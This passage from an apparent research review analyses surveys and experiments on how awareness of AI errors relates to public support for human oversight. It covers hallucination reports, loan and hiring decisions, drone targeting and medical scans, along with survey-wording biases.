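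In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 14% of people who write with AI said they had sent entire AI-written documents or messages without editing them. Some of these people may have read the text first and found nothing to change.

### Errors that nobody notices

All of this evidence on experience is limited because people can report only the errors they noticed. Suppose an AI gives someone *n* answers, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the person notices a share *d* of the wrong ones. That person will notice about *n* × *e* × *d* errors.

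Survey respondents who report noticing the same number of AI errors can have had very different experiences. Someone who gets 500 answers, of which 2% are wrong, and spots a fifth of the errors will notice two out of ten. Someone who gets 20 answers, of which 10% are wrong, and spots every error will also notice two.

The share of people who say they have "ever" noticed an AI error will keep growing as they go on using AI, even if the systems improve. If a fraction *e* of answers are wrong and a user notices a fraction *d* of those errors, the chance of noticing at least one error in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *ed*)ⁿ. If 3% of answers are wrong and the user notices a third of them, this chance is about 39% after 50 answers and 95% after 300. A rise in the share from one year to the next would therefore not be evidence that AI had become less reliable.

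The share of errors that people spot also varies by person and by kind of error, which makes groups harder to compare. Lawyers may report so much unreliability because AI is bad at law, but also because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases they cite. Errors can take a long time to surface. One researcher whom Anthropic interviewed recalled answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways". People can also mistake a correct answer for an error because it contradicts something they believe.

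Seeing errors doesn't necessarily reduce trust, either. In an earlier survey of AI users, YouGov found that 63% of the most avid users were concerned about accuracy, slightly more than the 59% of all users. But 82% of the avid users trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 69% of all users. Experience may teach people which answers they can rely on, or people who already trust AI may use it more. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

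Self-reported knowledge is no more reliable than self-reported experience. The 40% of Wisconsin respondents who said they know what hallucination means did not have to define it, and in a Rutgers University quiz, daily users of AI scored barely above average although most said they understood the basics. On agree-or-disagree questions, some respondents also tend to agree with whatever they read, which would inflate both the share who accept that AI can be wrong and the share who believe that a good prompt always gets the truth.

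The largest gap in these surveys is errors in decisions that an organisation makes about somebody else, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application, which oversight laws often cover. The surveys mostly record what people noticed in text they had asked for themselves, where they can look up a suspicious reference. An applicant turned down by a faulty scoring program may not even know that AI was involved, and so may have no error to report to a pollster.

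## Surveys of how many people want human oversight, and who they are

Large majorities of Americans want a person to stay in charge of AI. Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026 for the National AI Opinion Monitor. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. In a Johns Hopkins University survey in spring 2026, more than 70% wanted a right to a human. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that in an October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten US adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

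These figures measure different opinions. The Rutgers question concerns who makes the final decision in a particular case. People can choose whether to use a right to human intervention, like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, so someone could want that right and still be content for AI to decide most cases. AP-NORC asked about the government's priorities for AI in general, and the words "human control" may make people think of something more dramatic than a wrongly refused loan. A truck driver from Minnesota, quoted in the newspaper's report, mentioned *Terminator*, a film about killer robots.

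### Supervision or no AI at all

People who would not give AI the final call disagree about what should happen instead. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% of the Rutgers respondents said that AI should play no part. Fewer would let AI assist as long as it didn't make the final call (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). A law requiring managers to review an AI's hiring recommendations would satisfy the 34%, but not the larger number who want no AI in hiring.

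Swiss adults seem more open than Americans to sharing decisions with AI. In the 2023 survey by Baumann and colleagues, two-thirds of answers favoured humans and AI deciding together. Part of the difference comes from the choice of decisions, since the Swiss figure averages seven scenarios, including spotting fake news and pricing insurance. For weightier decisions, such as releasing a prisoner, stopping a therapy or choosing job candidates, about 40% wanted only humans to decide, which is closer to the American result.

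Rutgers University recruited respondents online and filled quotas for age, gender, race and region, so its sample is not random. That could shift the percentages by several points but is unlikely to explain a nine-to-one result.

### Knowledge, use and support

If people want oversight because they know that AI makes mistakes, those who know more about its mistakes should want more oversight. Testing this would take a survey that measures both knowledge of AI's mistakes and support for oversight in the same people. None of the surveys here did so directly. In place of knowledge of mistakes, they measured how much people use AI, how much they think they know about it, or how they score on general questions.

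People do not seem to learn much about AI by using it frequently. Rutgers University asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. In an April 2026 YouGov survey, 41% of daily users correctly identified the abbreviation "LLM" (large language model), not many more than the 34% of all adults who did.

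Someone who guessed on every statement in the Rutgers quiz would score 50% on average, so the result looks like guesswork. Rutgers University doesn't say in its announcement whether respondents could answer "don't know". If they could, the result would look better. For example, a person who answered "don't know" to 30% of the statements and got 48% right would have been right about 69% of the statements they did judge. But this would not change the comparison between daily users and everyone else, which is the more useful finding. A pollster can't assume that people who use AI often, or say they understand it, know about its errors.

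Frequent users are also no more supportive of regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults from a probability-based panel, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 71% among people who had not used AI in the past month, 70% among light users and 63% among heavy users. The groups are small enough that an eight-point gap could be chance. Still, heavy users have had the most opportunities to see AI fail, so if seeing failures were the main reason for wanting rules, their share should be the highest. But heavy users also get the most out of AI, which could offset whatever they learn from its mistakes.

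People who are more concerned about AI do not always trust its output less. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by random telephone calls in March 2026. Of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. But a quarter of the first group also thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about twice the share in the second group. This suggests that concern about AI does not come mainly from expecting wrong answers.

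Americans have become more worried about AI even as their view of its performance has improved. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share who think AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. But nearly four in ten adults now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's report on the same polling by Gallup and Bentley University. Something other than errors must therefore be driving at least part of the worry.

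### Statistical models of support for regulation

Researchers have used statistical models to identify which characteristics are associated with support for AI regulation when others are held constant. Regulation is broader than human oversight, since it also covers testing, bans and disclosure, but these studies are the most detailed evidence on who wants rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran the largest survey, described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28, with China highest (5.59) and India lowest (4.77).

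People who saw AI as a risk to society scored 0.63 points higher than otherwise similar people who saw it as an opportunity. But scores did not rise steadily with perceived risk, since people who placed themselves exactly in the middle scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw an opportunity. Differences by education and age were about as large as the gap between those who saw a risk and those who saw an opportunity. People with high education scored 0.66 points higher than those with low education, and people over 65 scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35.

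People who knew more about AI also supported regulation more, by 0.26 points. The knowledge test didn't cover how often AI is wrong, so this result doesn't show that awareness of error leads to support. To pass, respondents had to recognise face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI, and fewer than a quarter got all three questions right. Someone who follows the news would do well on this test and might also have firmer views on regulation, without knowing anything about error rates.

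Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. Each regulation aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and was either national or international. Respondents preferred safety, most strongly if they saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly. Those who passed the knowledge test favoured safety about as much as those who failed it, but had a stronger preference for governments over firms.

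Lundgren and Tallberg asked how predictable the consequences of AI are "for human society", so their finding about unpredictability doesn't measure whether people think AI gives inconsistent answers. A person could think chatbots are perfectly consistent and still have no idea what AI will do to jobs or elections.

In the United States, perceived risk was an even stronger predictor of support for strict measures. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of about 1,100 adults. They built their model in stages and checked how much of the variation in people's answers it explained at each one:

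| What the model included | Support for slowing AI development | Support for banning some advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, income and other background | 8% | 6% |
| Also trust in government, AI companies and AI | 28% | 20% |
| Also perceived risk | 46% | 46% |

Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by asking whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm the respondent, people in the US or future generations. In their model, people who feared harm more tended to support restrictions more. The questions again didn't ask specifically about everyday errors, so the results don't show whether wrong answers and bad decisions are among the harms people fear.

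A German survey came closer to asking about error. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews conducted in June 2023 with 1,506 people, about 90% of whom wanted legal requirements for AI. How well informed people felt accounted for an estimated 0.5% of the variation in whether they wanted these requirements, and the belief that AI will spread more misinformation accounted for essentially none. Political preference accounted for 13%, recent exposure to AI in the media for 12%, and people's view of the EU's planned AI rules for 33%.

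Fear was more strongly related to how strict people wanted the rules to be. Of those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Support for having some rules varies little because nine in ten people want them. Even among Germans who found the EU's plans too strict, 73% wanted legal requirements. A widespread belief, such as the awareness that AI can be wrong, could therefore raise overall support without helping a statistical model explain the differences between people.

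Findings on education differ between studies. More educated people were more supportive of regulation in the seven-country study, but education made no difference to support for slowdowns or bans in the American one. In Switzerland in 2023, university graduates wanted somewhat less human control over decisions than people with other advanced qualifications. These results may be compatible, because a person can want firm rules for AI and be more willing to let it decide under those rules. Support for regulation may therefore not be a good measure of support for oversight.

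The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can use that question to judge the current government. The gap was smaller when Rutgers University asked which policy people prefer, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

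Many people also evidently support AI regulation that they doubt the government can deliver. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Such doubt is hard to reconcile with the idea that people support rules because they have judged them likely to reduce errors.

### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

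The two Swiss surveys allow a rare comparison of views before and after hallucination became widely known. Baumann and colleagues ran the first in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the second in July and August 2023. Both times they asked about the best way to make seven kinds of decision. The answers, averaged over the seven, changed as follows.

| Preferred way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
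|---|---|---|
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Human decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decides, a human always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The increase in respondents who wanted humans alone to make the decisions is large for a 17-month period. Most of the fall in support for shared decision-making came from the option in which AI decides and a human always checks, which is the arrangement closest to a review requirement.

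Baumann and colleagues think that news stories about hallucination, bias and other failures of language models probably contributed. This is plausible, but they didn't measure what respondents knew about errors in either year, and they say their study does not establish causes. During those 17 months, the share of Swiss news articles that mention AI also grew rapidly, and members of parliament raised the subject far more often. Someone who read about AI replacing office workers, or about experts warning of catastrophe, could have turned against AI decisions without hearing about hallucination.

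The seven decisions also had little to do with chatbots. They included granting loans, setting insurance premiums and releasing prisoners, which are mostly jobs for scoring tools. If reports of hallucination did cause the change, people must have concluded from chatbots' failures that other kinds of AI are unreliable too. Alternatively, the phrase "artificial intelligence" may have come to mean something different to them. Baumann and colleagues gave the same definition both times but acknowledge they can't be sure everyone had the same thing in mind.

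In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 90% of answers called for a human to decide, share the decision or check it. In 2023, 92% did. Publicity about chatbot errors may help to explain why some people stopped wanting AI involved at all, but it cannot explain the wish for a human in the process, which was already widespread. Older stories about faulty algorithms might explain part of that wish, as might reasons unrelated to error.

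### When the AI is more accurate

The most direct question about accuracy came from the Quinnipiac University Poll, whose interviewers asked people to suppose it had been proven that an AI tool "is more accurate than a human in reading medical scans". When asked whether they would prefer to rely on information from the AI alone, a human alone, or both, 81% of respondents chose both, 14% chose the human alone, and 3% chose the AI alone.

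In total, 95% wanted a human involved, even assuming the AI was better. The result held across the population. Among Democrats, 85% chose the combination of human and AI, as did 78% of Republicans, 87% of people with a four-year degree and 78% of those without one. The clearest difference was by income. Among people in households earning less than $50,000 a year, 20% wanted to rely on the human alone, about twice the share in any higher income group.

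This is the strongest polling evidence that concern about AI error doesn't fully explain support for human oversight. If people wanted a human only because they thought AI was less accurate, most should have stopped wanting one once they assumed AI was more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, took the result as a sign of the lack of trust in AI found throughout the poll.

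Another reading is possible, because review by a less accurate person can still reduce an AI's errors. Suppose an AI misses 4% of tumours, a radiologist independently misses 8%, and the hospital follows up whenever either of them sees a tumour. Together they would miss only 0.04 × 0.08, or about 0.3%. But there would be more false alarms. If the AI wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients and the radiologist 7%, the hospital would call back about 12% of them. In practice the reduction in missed tumours would be smaller, because humans and AI systems tend to struggle with some of the same scans. Wanting both to check each scan is still sensible for anyone who fears a missed tumour more than a false alarm.

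Quinnipiac's question doesn't distinguish between these readings, because it compares the AI only with a human working alone. A pollster could distinguish between them by also telling respondents that the AI alone makes fewer mistakes than the AI and a radiologist together. Respondents who believed this and still chose the combination would be giving up accuracy for something else, such as a doctor who can explain the result or take responsibility for it.

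The 14% who chose the human alone turned down the AI even as an adviser, although the question assumed that the AI was more accurate. They may have doubted that assumption, as people may doubt any claim that a company's product is "proven", or they may have had a reason unrelated to accuracy. They are a much smaller share than the roughly half of Rutgers respondents who wanted no AI in several important decisions. Proof of accuracy might persuade many people to accept AI as an assistant, but the two polls asked about different decisions, and Quinnipiac didn't ask a comparison group about scans without mentioning proof.

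Other polling suggests that many people would still have doubts after such proof. YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans trusted AI to provide accurate information, but only 32% trusted it to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. Better accuracy could help with bias, since a system that misjudges one group more often than another is making errors. It would do less to reassure people who doubt that a machine can make an ethical decision.

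The word "combination" is also ambiguous in a way that matters for policy. It could mean that a radiologist reads every scan and consults the AI when unsure, or that the AI reads every scan and a radiologist signs off on the report. Respondents did not have to say who should prevail when the two disagree. They also gave a preference about medical care, not an opinion about what the law should require.

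### Cause, cost and wording

None of these surveys can show that knowing about errors causes people to want oversight. People who dislike AI may look harder for its mistakes, remember them longer and also favour strict rules, so the two could go together without one causing the other. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help, because researchers could see whether those who encounter a serious error later become keener on oversight. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, four months apart, and found no clear change in their views on regulation, but it did not ask whether they had encountered any AI errors in between.

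The polls also leave out the cost of oversight and the delays it could cause. Spending five minutes on each of 60,000 scans a year would take 5,000 hours of radiologists' time, or about three full-time jobs. Patients would face higher fees, higher taxes or a longer wait as a result. Quinnipiac offered the combination of human and AI at no extra cost, and few people turn down a free second opinion. The 81% combines respondents who would wait an extra month for a human to confirm a result with those who would wait only an extra day.

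Support is lower when a question mentions a tradeoff. In the Rutgers survey, 76% or 77% wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to judge people, and fewer than 6% disagreed. When asked to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict and 25% chose minimal. The two questions also cover different policies, so wording is not the only difference between them.

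Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment required respondents to make a similar choice. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. This gap understates their preference because both regulations had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so respondents had to decide on other grounds. In the other pairs, respondents chose safety roughly 60% of the time. That is well below the eight in ten who told AP-NORC that human control is highly important. AP-NORC's respondents could call every goal important, and about as many of them said the same about protecting workers.

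People's tendency to agree with survey statements can also inflate support. Bullock and colleagues included two opposite statements that allow a rough check. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 4.90 to "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 to the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". Consistent answers would add up to 8, because someone who gives one statement a 6 should give its opposite a 2. The averages add up to 8.30, which suggests that the tendency to agree raised each one by about 0.15 points. Correcting for it would lower support from 4.90 to 4.75, still above the midpoint of 4.

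That is reassuring for questions about regulation, but the evidence is a single pair of statements from 2023, and people who see both versions in one questionnaire may try to be consistent. Questions about human oversight may be more sensitive to wording, because "human control" sounds good in itself and the alternative, AI beyond human control, sounds alarming. A more demanding question would describe the oversight in plain terms, include its cost and the number of errors it catches, and offer a reasonable alternative, such as stricter testing before an AI system is used.

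## Experiments that tell people how often an AI errs

Survey experiments can show more about causes than ordinary surveys can. Researchers randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group different information, for example that an AI made a serious mistake or that it is more accurate than a person. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a clear difference in their answers must come from what they read.

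### From one failed algorithm to the next

News of an AI failure usually concerns one system in one place, so it can create support for a general rule only if people generalize from it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested whether people do this in *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 studies with 3,724 people.

In the first study, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation in 2016. Half read that an algorithm had made the recalculation, as in the real case, and half read that a person had. Participants who had read about an algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm used by the state of Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, while the others rated a person working for that state. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm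 and 4.84 for the person.

The researchers found the same pattern with a story about errors in Universal Credit, a British benefit (4.81 against 4.30), and one about a Michigan couple wrongly accused of unemployment fraud (5.30 against 4.78). They use the term algorithmic transference for people's tendency to generalize from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalize from one person's failure to other people. The effect is modest, about half a point in each of these studies.

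Every participant read about a failure, so the studies don't show how much the news raised expectations of error. People may already have thought algorithms more error-prone before reading it. To limit this problem, Longoni and colleagues began a later study of 502 people by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77.

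People seem to generalise more from algorithms because they think algorithms are much the same. Participants in the later study rated how similar either the algorithms or the people doing this kind of work across the country were. The average rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected error.

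Participants who knew more about AI generalised from the algorithm's failure as readily as those who knew less. Their knowledge was measured with 16 multiple-choice questions about AI and algorithms, of which they got 9.9 right on average, compared with about 5.3 expected from guessing. The Michigan fraud study had suggested the same, since its participants all worked or had trained in technology. The researchers acknowledge that the 16-question test left out everyday knowledge of AI products. It also tested general knowledge, but the useful thing to know here was whether different states use the same software.

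In a further study, some participants also read that states rely on different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. Expected error for the next algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer clearly different from the figure for a person (4.45). The added text nearly gave participants the answer, but a general dislike of algorithms should have kept expected error high anyway.

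Algorithmic transference isn't always a mistake, because two agencies that buy the same program share its faults, and two that build on the same language model may also share faults. Longoni and colleagues, however, think government systems are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own. The researchers ran these studies before the release of ChatGPT and used stories about benefits and fraud systems, so the results don't show whether people who learn that a chatbot invents references also expect more errors from a program that scores loan applications.

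Reading about a failed algorithm also made people less willing to deal with an agency that used one. They were less inclined to apply for disability benefits, family assistance or consumer protection than people who had read about a person's failure. In another study, participants read that an algorithm, or an employee, responsible for preventing child abuse at a Pennsylvania police department had failed. They then rated their trust in a Rhode Island police department that used an algorithm, or a person, for the same job. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person.

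Expected error accounted for only about a quarter of that difference in trust (0.36 of 1.50 points) and between 24% and 30% of the differences in willingness to apply. These shares are rough, because a single rating is an imperfect measure of how much error someone expects. But they suggest that when people turn away from AI after hearing about a failure, most of the reaction may come from something other than expecting more mistakes.

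### Putting a person in charge

One of the 13 studies directly concerned human oversight. Its 304 participants read that about 35% to 40% of disability benefit calculations are inaccurate and, depending on their group, that most of those done in Michigan by an algorithm or by a person had been wrong. They then rated the chance of wrong calculations in Ohio. The average rating was 5.39 for an algorithm that made the final decision and 4.60 for a person. In a third, human-in-the-loop condition, participants read about Michigan's failed algorithm and then about an Ohio algorithm that would make an initial calculation for a person to decide on. Their average rating was 4.30, clearly lower than for the algorithm alone and not significantly different from the rating for a person.

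This is good evidence that people believe a human reviewer would catch an AI's mistakes, which is one step in the argument from error to oversight. Two groups read the same bad news about an algorithm, and adding a person lowered expected error by 1.09 points, over twice the effect of transference in the first study. Participants were not told how carefully the person would check or how often the person would be right. The wording may have contributed to the effect, since the researchers described the arrangement as "augmented intelligence", which enhances what human intelligence can do.

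The result is weaker as evidence that people want oversight. Participants expected a supervised algorithm to make about as many errors as a person working alone. Someone who believes that has no accuracy-based reason to prefer supervised AI to no AI. The researchers also didn't ask participants which of these they would choose or what the law should require.

### A pilot or an autonomous drone

Other researchers have given people favorable information about a machine's accuracy. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022 about an imaginary United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander who wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village can use either a drone whose human pilot picks the target or an autonomous drone that picks its own. Either could mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents read different information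 about that risk, then said which drone the commander should use.

| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the drones compare | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | about 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | about 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | about 66% |

The last three percentages are approximate and follow from the odds ratios that the researchers published.

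Most respondents preferred a human pilot, but many would not accept extra civilian deaths to keep one. Roughly seven in eight chose the piloted drone when the risks were equal, but a majority chose the autonomous drone when the piloted one was only somewhat more dangerous to civilians. About a third chose the piloted drone even when it was much more dangerous. They may have disbelieved the figures, or they may have objected to autonomous drones however accurate they were. The difference between the responses to the somewhat higher and much higher risks was small and could be chance.

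Expectations of error explain part of the initial aversion. In a separate survey, 300 people read the scenario without any risk figures and estimated the chance of hitting the wrong target. Their estimates averaged around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People were more likely to choose the autonomous drone the lower they rated its risk relative to the piloted one's. But people who thought the two were about equally risky still tended to choose the piloted one.

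Respondents also explained their choices in their own words. In the group that read nothing about relative risk, most of those who chose the pilot mentioned error, for example saying that a person was better at telling civilians from fighters. Some objected on principle, including one who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Only 8 of the 216 people in this group mentioned responsibility.

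Accountability seems to have mattered little here, although the lack of it is one of the main arguments against these weapons. A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held to account for unlawful deaths. They were not significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In another sample of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose it. People who were more concerned about human dignity were more likely to choose the pilot, except in the two groups where the pilot was more likely to kill civilians.

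The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected to an earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz, which had also found that opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. She argued that all of his hypothetical scenarios favoured the weapons, and that scenarios in which they went wrong would have pushed opinion the other way (Duck of Minerva, *how not to measure the public conscience*, 2016). The 2022 experiment is open to a similar complaint, because no group read that the autonomous drone was the riskier one. But only 7% chose that drone to begin with, so that information could hardly have lowered its support. Respondents who answered "neither" also had to pick a drone anyway, so the 61% may include people who wanted no strike at all.

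The effect also appears outside the United States. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which counts against the suspicion that Americans had accepted the drone only because its targets were terrorists.

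People's support for military AI depends on how much control humans keep when they are told nothing about its accuracy. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The study was not an experiment and included no error rates. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI took over more of the decision. In every country the least popular use was a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention", but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

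That lukewarm rating contrasts with the 7% who chose the autonomous drone. The surveys were more than three years apart and described different weapons, but the difference in question format probably also contributed to the gap. When people rate one system at a time, they can accept it and still like another better. A choice between two systems shows only which one they prefer, so a mild but widespread preference for a human can look like near-total rejection of the machine.

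Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society. People who thought it morally wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the fully autonomous lethal system, but their support for the six uses taken together hardly differed from other people's. Moral objections to AI decisions may therefore greatly reduce support for some applications while hardly affecting support for others.

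### Varying error and human involvement separately

In the drone experiment, respondents could reduce the risk to civilians only by giving up the pilot. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, separated accuracy from human involvement. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

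The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. In some, the AI decided alone. In others, a human decided after seeing the AI's suggestions, or chose among the applicants who passed the AI's screening. Some systems also offered an appeal to a human, the option of a human evaluation from the start, an explanation of the decision or an independent audit for bias. The researchers set each feature at random, so they could estimate how much each one raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

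| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
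| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued adding a human about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. If they wanted the human in order to catch errors, they should have valued the human more in systems that made more errors. If applicants expected a human to rescue half of the qualified people whom the AI wrongly rejected, they would expect the human to save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. Each percentage point of error changed the chance of choosing a system by about 1.4 points, so adding a human should have raised that chance by about 7 points at the lowest error rate and about 21 at the highest.

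The effect of including a human did not rise with the error rate. A human added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% may not be real, since it was significant under one statistical method but not another. The value of an appeal also stayed about the same as errors increased, although an appeal is the most obvious remedy for a wrongful rejection.

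Job seekers valued having a human choose among the applicants who passed an AI's screening almost as highly as having a human see every applicant, even though a human who sees only those who passed can't reverse the AI's rejections. The difference between the two did not grow with the error rate.

Another explanation for these results is that respondents may have taken the stated error rate as the final one, after any human involvement. A human could not then reduce it further, so a higher rate would be no reason to value the human more. But in that case people were choosing a human over an AI with the same number of wrongful rejections, which is also hard to explain by concern about those errors. People may instead want a human to catch mistakes, but not want one more strongly when there are more mistakes. Wang and colleagues add that applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that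 errs often, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate suggests.

Every system in the experiment wrongly rejected at least one in ten qualified applicants, so the results don't show how people would feel about a human's role in a nearly perfect system. Human involvement and appeals added no delay or expense. The job seekers had signed up to an online panel and are not a representative sample.

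People will trade some accuracy for speed. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes an experiment in which 987 Americans chose between public servants and a faster but less accurate AI for deciding welfare claims. The public servants took eight weeks. The AI was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. Among participants who answered from their own point of view, a decision one week sooner made up for a 2.4-percentage-point loss in accuracy.

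### Choosing the machine and still wanting both

The drone experiment and the Quinnipiac poll on medical scans have compatible results because they offered different choices. Most respondents in the experiment gave up the human pilot for a modest gain in accuracy, but they could not choose to have both a human and an AI. The poll offered that option, and 81% of respondents wanted it even if the AI was more accurate.

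Suppose someone would accept up to three extra errors in every 100 decisions to have a human involved. A human working alone makes 10 errors, an AI alone makes 5, and an AI with a human reviewer makes 6. This person would choose the AI over the human, who makes five more errors, but would also choose to have the AI's decisions reviewed, because the reviewer adds only one error.

More generally, let *h* be the number of extra errors that someone will accept for human involvement. They prefer the AI to a person if the person makes over *h* more errors than the AI, and they prefer supervised AI to AI alone if supervision adds fewer than *h* errors. If they believe that supervision reduces errors, as the benefits study suggests many people do, they will choose it even when *h* is zero. Learning that an AI is accurate should therefore persuade people to give up human-only decisions much more easily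 than to give up human oversight.

*h* evidently depends on the decision. It was small for most people in the drone experiment and large for job seekers, although Wang and colleagues caution that their averages aren't exchange rates between features. Job seekers were choosing how an employer would judge them, whereas the drone respondents were choosing for a commander and for villagers in another country. The drone scenario also gave people little besides the risk figures to compare the drones by, so those figures probably counted for more than they would in a real debate.

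### Information about risks other than error

People can also come to oppose AI without learning that it makes more mistakes. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, some respondents read only about AI's benefits, while others also read about one of three risks of delegation: dependence on the AI, opaque decisions, or decisions that people can't effectively challenge.

Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also reading about any one of the risks brought it below the level for human officials. Agreement that people are losing control rose from 4.14 for human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43, depending on the risk. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

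The paragraph on challenging decisions was partly about error, since it covered the difficulty of holding an AI to account, particularly when its decisions are wrong. But the paragraphs on dependence and on opaque decisions had effects of about the same size. If people cared only about accuracy, a warning that government could no longer manage without a well-performing AI should have had much less effect.

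These comparisons have the opposite bias to the one Carpenter complained of. Respondents read about the drawbacks of AI, but no group read about the drawbacks of human officials, who can also be opaque and hard to challenge. Part of the drop in trust may therefore be a reaction to reading any criticism of government. No group read about error rates either, so the experiment can't show whether errors would have worried people more or less than dependence did.

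### What the experiments measured

These experiments recorded several different reactions to AI, and none of them recorded support for a human oversight requirement.

| Experiment | Information that varied | Answers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues | Whether an algorithm or a person had failed | Expected errors, willingness to apply for services, trust |
| *Algorithmic Aversion?* | Relative risk to civilians, accountability of officers | Choice between two drones |
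| Wang and colleagues | Error rate, human role, appeals and other features | Choice between two hiring systems, acceptability of each |
| *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* | Speed and wrongful rejections | Preference for an AI or a public servant |
| Wuttke and colleagues | Benefits of AI and risks of delegation | Trust in government, sense of control, wish for more or less AI |

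People's choices between systems may not reflect their opinions about the law. A job seeker may prefer employers who have a human make the decision and still think employers should be free to let an AI make it.

The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg did ask about rules, but it varied the design of the regulation, not what people knew about errors. Cremaschi and colleagues cite research finding that support for AI regulation tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, including discrimination in automated decisions. That research is more relevant here because such discrimination is often a systematic error. But a person who reads about a biased benefits program may want the government to ban it rather than require human oversight.

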